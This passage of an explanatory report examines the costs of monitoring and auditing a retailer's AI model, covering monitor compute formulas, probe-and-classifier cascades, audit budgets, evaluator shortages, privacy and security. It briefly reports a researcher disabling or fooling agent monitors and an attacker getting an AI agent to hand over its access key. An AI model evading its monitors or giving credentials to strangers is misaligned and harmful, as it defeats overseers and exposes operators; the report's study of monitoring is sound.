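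Reviewers cost the retailer far more than the computing used for monitoring. If the assistant costs $20,000 a month to run and reviewers cost $30 an hour, the 3.5% for computing comes to $700 a month and the reviewers to about $16,300. Using more computing to save reviewers' time can save money. The second monitor in the earlier example, which dismissed 86% of the false alerts, would cut the reading to about 113 hours and save about $13,000 a month, but the retailer would miss another 45 violations.

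### Longer tasks cost more to watch

A shopping conversation may have ten messages, but an AI agent that writes software may produce hundreds in a single task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of monitoring one task with a language model. In simplified form, it is

cost = *κ*ᵢₙ × (tokens read) + *κ*ₒᵤₜ × *N*ₛ × (tokens written)

where *κ*ᵢₙ and *κ*ₒᵤₜ are the prices of reading and writing a token, and *N*ₛ is the number of times the monitor scores the same material so that the operator can average the results. The prices differ by roughly a factor of ten between cheap and expensive models. Some of the monitors in the benchmark took five samples for each score, which multiplies the writing cost by five.

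The number of tokens read depends on how much of the history the monitor re-reads. If each message has 500 tokens, the totals are:

| What the monitor reads | Task with 200 messages | Task with 400 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each message once, on its own | 100,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| The whole history, every 20 messages | 550,000 tokens | 2.1 million tokens |
| The whole history, after every message | 10 million tokens | 40 million tokens |

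The first option requires the least reading, but it would miss violations such as the kettle reply, which depend on two messages together. The third catches such cases soonest, but doubling the length of the task quadruples the reading. Reading once every 20 messages requires much less reading, but the agent may take up to 20 steps before anyone notices a problem.

Operators can reduce the computation needed for re-reading by caching, which means saving the monitor's computations for text it has already processed. Cunningham and colleagues say that caching lets their monitor check a reply repeatedly, together with the prompt, without significant overhead.

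Participants in the NIST workshops also said that "lengthy agentic tasks" strain resources. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to use slightly weaker models or spend more on computing to keep agents' behaviour open to monitoring, a trade-off called a "monitorability tax". One workshop participant said monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical, or companies must be willing to pay more for it. The NIST report doesn't estimate how much more.

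### What developers have measured

The cost of monitoring can depend heavily on its design, according to Anthropic's published figures. Its 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues later tested a single classifier that read each reply together with its prompt. It was harder to defeat but cost about 50% more than the earlier system.

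They next put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size and cost of the main one. It passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, because it read everything:

(1/3) / (1/3 + 10%) ≈ 77%

Further savings therefore had to come mainly from the first stage. The researchers replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reuses numbers the monitored model has already computed. This made the whole system more than 40 times cheaper than the single classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, reports Anthropic's estimate that this approach adds roughly 1% to computing costs on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

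Anthropic's figures are roughly consistent with each other. Increasing 23.7% by half gives about 36%, and a fortieth of that is about 0.9%. But the company changed the monitored models between tests, and all the figures are its own.

Other developers have reported savings compared with a more expensive monitor, which don't show how much monitoring adds to the cost of running the model:

| Design | Reported cost |
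|---|---|
| Anthropic, separate classifiers for prompts and replies (2025) | 23.7% added to the cost of running the model |
| Anthropic, probe first, then probe and classifier (2026) | Roughly 1% added |
| Google DeepMind, probe alone | Less than 1/10,000 of the cost of a language model as monitor |
| Google DeepMind, probe first, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 1/50 of the cost of using Flash on everything |

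Kramár and colleagues describe a version of the last design that sends about 8% of cases to Flash. If all prompts cost the same to check, those checks alone would cost about 1/12 as much as using Flash on everything, so the 1/50 figure probably comes from a setting that sends fewer or shorter prompts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found a smaller saving. Combining probes with a language model performed as well as the language model alone, at a third to a half of the cost.

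Because the retailer rents its model, it can get these savings only if its supplier runs the probe. Otherwise, it has to pay for a separate classifier.

None of these figures covers monitoring agents' actions. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves outside tools, and describes the computing cost as significant. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI sometimes runs a larger safety model in parallel with the product so that customers don't have to wait, although this check may finish too late to block a reply.

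### What an audit costs

Gomez and colleagues compare the costs of internal audits at companies that develop advanced AI, using ratings instead of prices:

| Level | Cost | Main reason | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | Scarce specialists, secure access to the model and repeated tests | High, because a release may have to wait for the results |
| System | Medium | Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work | Medium |
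| Governance | Low | Established methods that need few special tools | Low |
| All three | Highest in total | A team with many different skills, although they can share evidence | Medium, if the company spreads the audits out |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. The researchers add that many developers already let outsiders test their models, so a model audit may cost these developers less than it would cost one with no such testing in place.

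We can't infer a normal fee from the reviews at AI developers either. METR takes no payment for them, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion in a five-year programme, which doesn't give a price for a single review. Fees from other industries can also mislead. In Gujarat, for example, the usual fee for a pollution audit was less than the cost of a proper one.

The retailer can still estimate the hours. The following budget is hypothetical:

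| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read 3,000 random conversations at two minutes each | 100 |
| Read 400 unflagged conversations about withdrawn products | 13 |
| Write, send and score 200 test questions | 20 |
| Hold eight interviews, with preparation and notes | 32 |
| Check the monitor's settings, the product list and the log | 40 |
| Plan the audit, write the report and check the repairs | 75 |
| **Total** | **280** |

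At $180 an hour, this comes to about $50,000. The retailer's own engineers would also have to extract the log and answer questions.

The total can depend more on the choice of sample than on the hourly rate. Supporting the 1-in-10,000 claim would cost $180,000 in reading time with 30,000 random conversations, but $900 with 150 conversations about withdrawn products. The retailer should therefore specify the claim, the sample and the access when it asks auditors for quotes, or the prices won't be comparable.

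The length of an audit is a poor guide to its price. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Over seven weeks, two full-time auditors would work 560 hours, while one half-time auditor would work 140.

Computing can also be the largest cost of an audit. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. At $180 an hour, that time would cost about $26,000, not counting their work elsewhere. METR used $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

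### Too few evaluators

Money alone won't produce enough auditors. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to hire qualified experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation with too few experts could have "blind spots and overconfidence", because nobody there would know what to monitor. Rao and colleagues also cite research which found that many US federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms.

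METR, which depends on donations, shows how small the best-known evaluators are. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. It has since obtained commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

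METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, from April 2026, says METR has 30 people, and Business Standard cites a later report of around 35. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. Business Standard also reports that METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the shortage was of talent, not money.

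The six METR employees who work inside Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff. METR would have to nearly double its staff to station teams of that size at the other five companies that signed the White House Accord.

A small team can still find important faults. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a single researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read his or her notes, much as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

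### Privacy

The retailer's log contains names, addresses and sometimes medical details, such as a customer's description of a burn. Each copy kept for auditors is one more that someone could steal or misuse. Removing names isn't enough. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of a person's activity can still identify them. They also cite a study in which automatic detectors of personal data mostly missed the sensitive information in sexually explicit chats.

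One remedy is aggregation, or storing counts instead of conversations. A table could show that the assistant refused 12% of refund requests from customers writing in a second language and 8% of those from other customers. An auditor could see the gap from this table, but not whether the refusals were justified. In small groups, a count of one may still reveal who the customer was. The NIST report describes this as a trade-off between privacy and detail, and notes that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying usage patterns, can't establish what users intended.

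The retailer could also limit how long it keeps conversations. Suppose it deletes most of them after three months but keeps a random 1% for longer. Those 10,000 conversations from each month are enough to estimate violation rates, but not to find most of the customers the retailer needs to warn. If a fault produces 1,000 dangerous replies a month and an auditor discovers it after nine months, the log will contain the 3,000 most recent ones and only about 60 of the 6,000 before that. The retailer could use its sales records to warn everyone who bought the product, but it would no longer know who had received most of the earlier replies.

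With tiered access, the retailer would give each person only the data their job requires. Managers might see the counts, and reviewers might see the conversations without names and addresses. Only the auditor would see the full log and order records, perhaps in a controlled room where nobody can copy data. But too little access can cause reviewers to miss real violations. For example, a reviewer without the order record can't tell that "my white kettle" is a withdrawn model.

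### Security

Auditors can become targets of attacks. METR (2026) describes two incidents it considers near-misses. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher put an AI-built dashboard on a personal cloud server, and a fault silently turned off the login. An attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its access key, then used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. The AI developer had provided that access for free.

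METR divides its data into four tiers, from published results to trade secrets such as model designs. The researcher whose key was stolen had no access to the two most sensitive tiers, so the key worked only for public models. Tiered access limited the damage, but it works only if staff put each record in the right tier. In May, METR discovered that it had exposed a way to search a database that was meant for less sensitive material but also contained some data from private models. An outside security researcher found the fault. Attackers had also briefly probed the exposed page, but METR found no evidence that they obtained private data.

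METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and paid for more outside testing. An evaluator with deeper access has to bear more of these costs, so a small audit firm might have to refuse work it is otherwise qualified to do.

### Alert fatigue and engineers' time

The March theft also shows how people can get used to warnings. METR's staff regularly ran large tests and received many meaningless error messages, so a surge in use didn't look unusual. METR had not set a spending limit on the key. Afterwards, it added spending alerts where possible and worked to remove "noise" alerts.

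The retailer's reviewers would read about 11 false alerts for every real one. If tired reviewers dismissed a fifth of the 900 real alerts, the retailer would act on only 720, reducing the effective recall from 90% to 72%. The retailer could measure how often reviewers make this mistake by secretly mixing conversations with known answers into the queue. It could also group repeated alerts about the same product, but a reviewer who reads only one conversation per group may miss a different problem in another.

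Monitoring also takes engineers' time. Kramár and colleagues found that training their probes on long prompts would cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they designed probes that could learn from short prompts. Someone also has to maintain the log, update the rules and test each new version of the monitor. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that counting only computing costs can leave out this hidden labour.

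### Where a small organisation could start

A shop with 5,000 conversations a month and no AI specialist can't copy Anthropic or hire six evaluators, but it could begin with a few inexpensive steps:

1. List the replies that could seriously hurt someone, and have the assistant transfer those questions to a person.
2. Keep a log that includes the model version, and set a date for deleting it.
3. Add one simple monitor for the worst failure. At the retailer's error rates, it would raise about 55 alerts a month, which would take less than three hours to read.
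4. Read 100 random conversations without alerts each month, which takes just over three hours.
5. Repeat 30 saved test questions whenever the supplier updates the model.
6. Every three months, have someone who doesn't run the assistant spend half a day checking the alerts, the product list and the off switch.

This comes to about eight hours a month. After a year of clean samples, the upper bound on the violation rate would fall from 3% to 0.25%, provided the assistant and its work haven't changed much.

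The shop could also buy monitoring software or use a free tool. Rao and colleagues say the market for both is growing quickly, but one workshop participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial products. Before relying on one, the shop should test it on conversations people have already labelled, including some that contain the failure it most wants to prevent.
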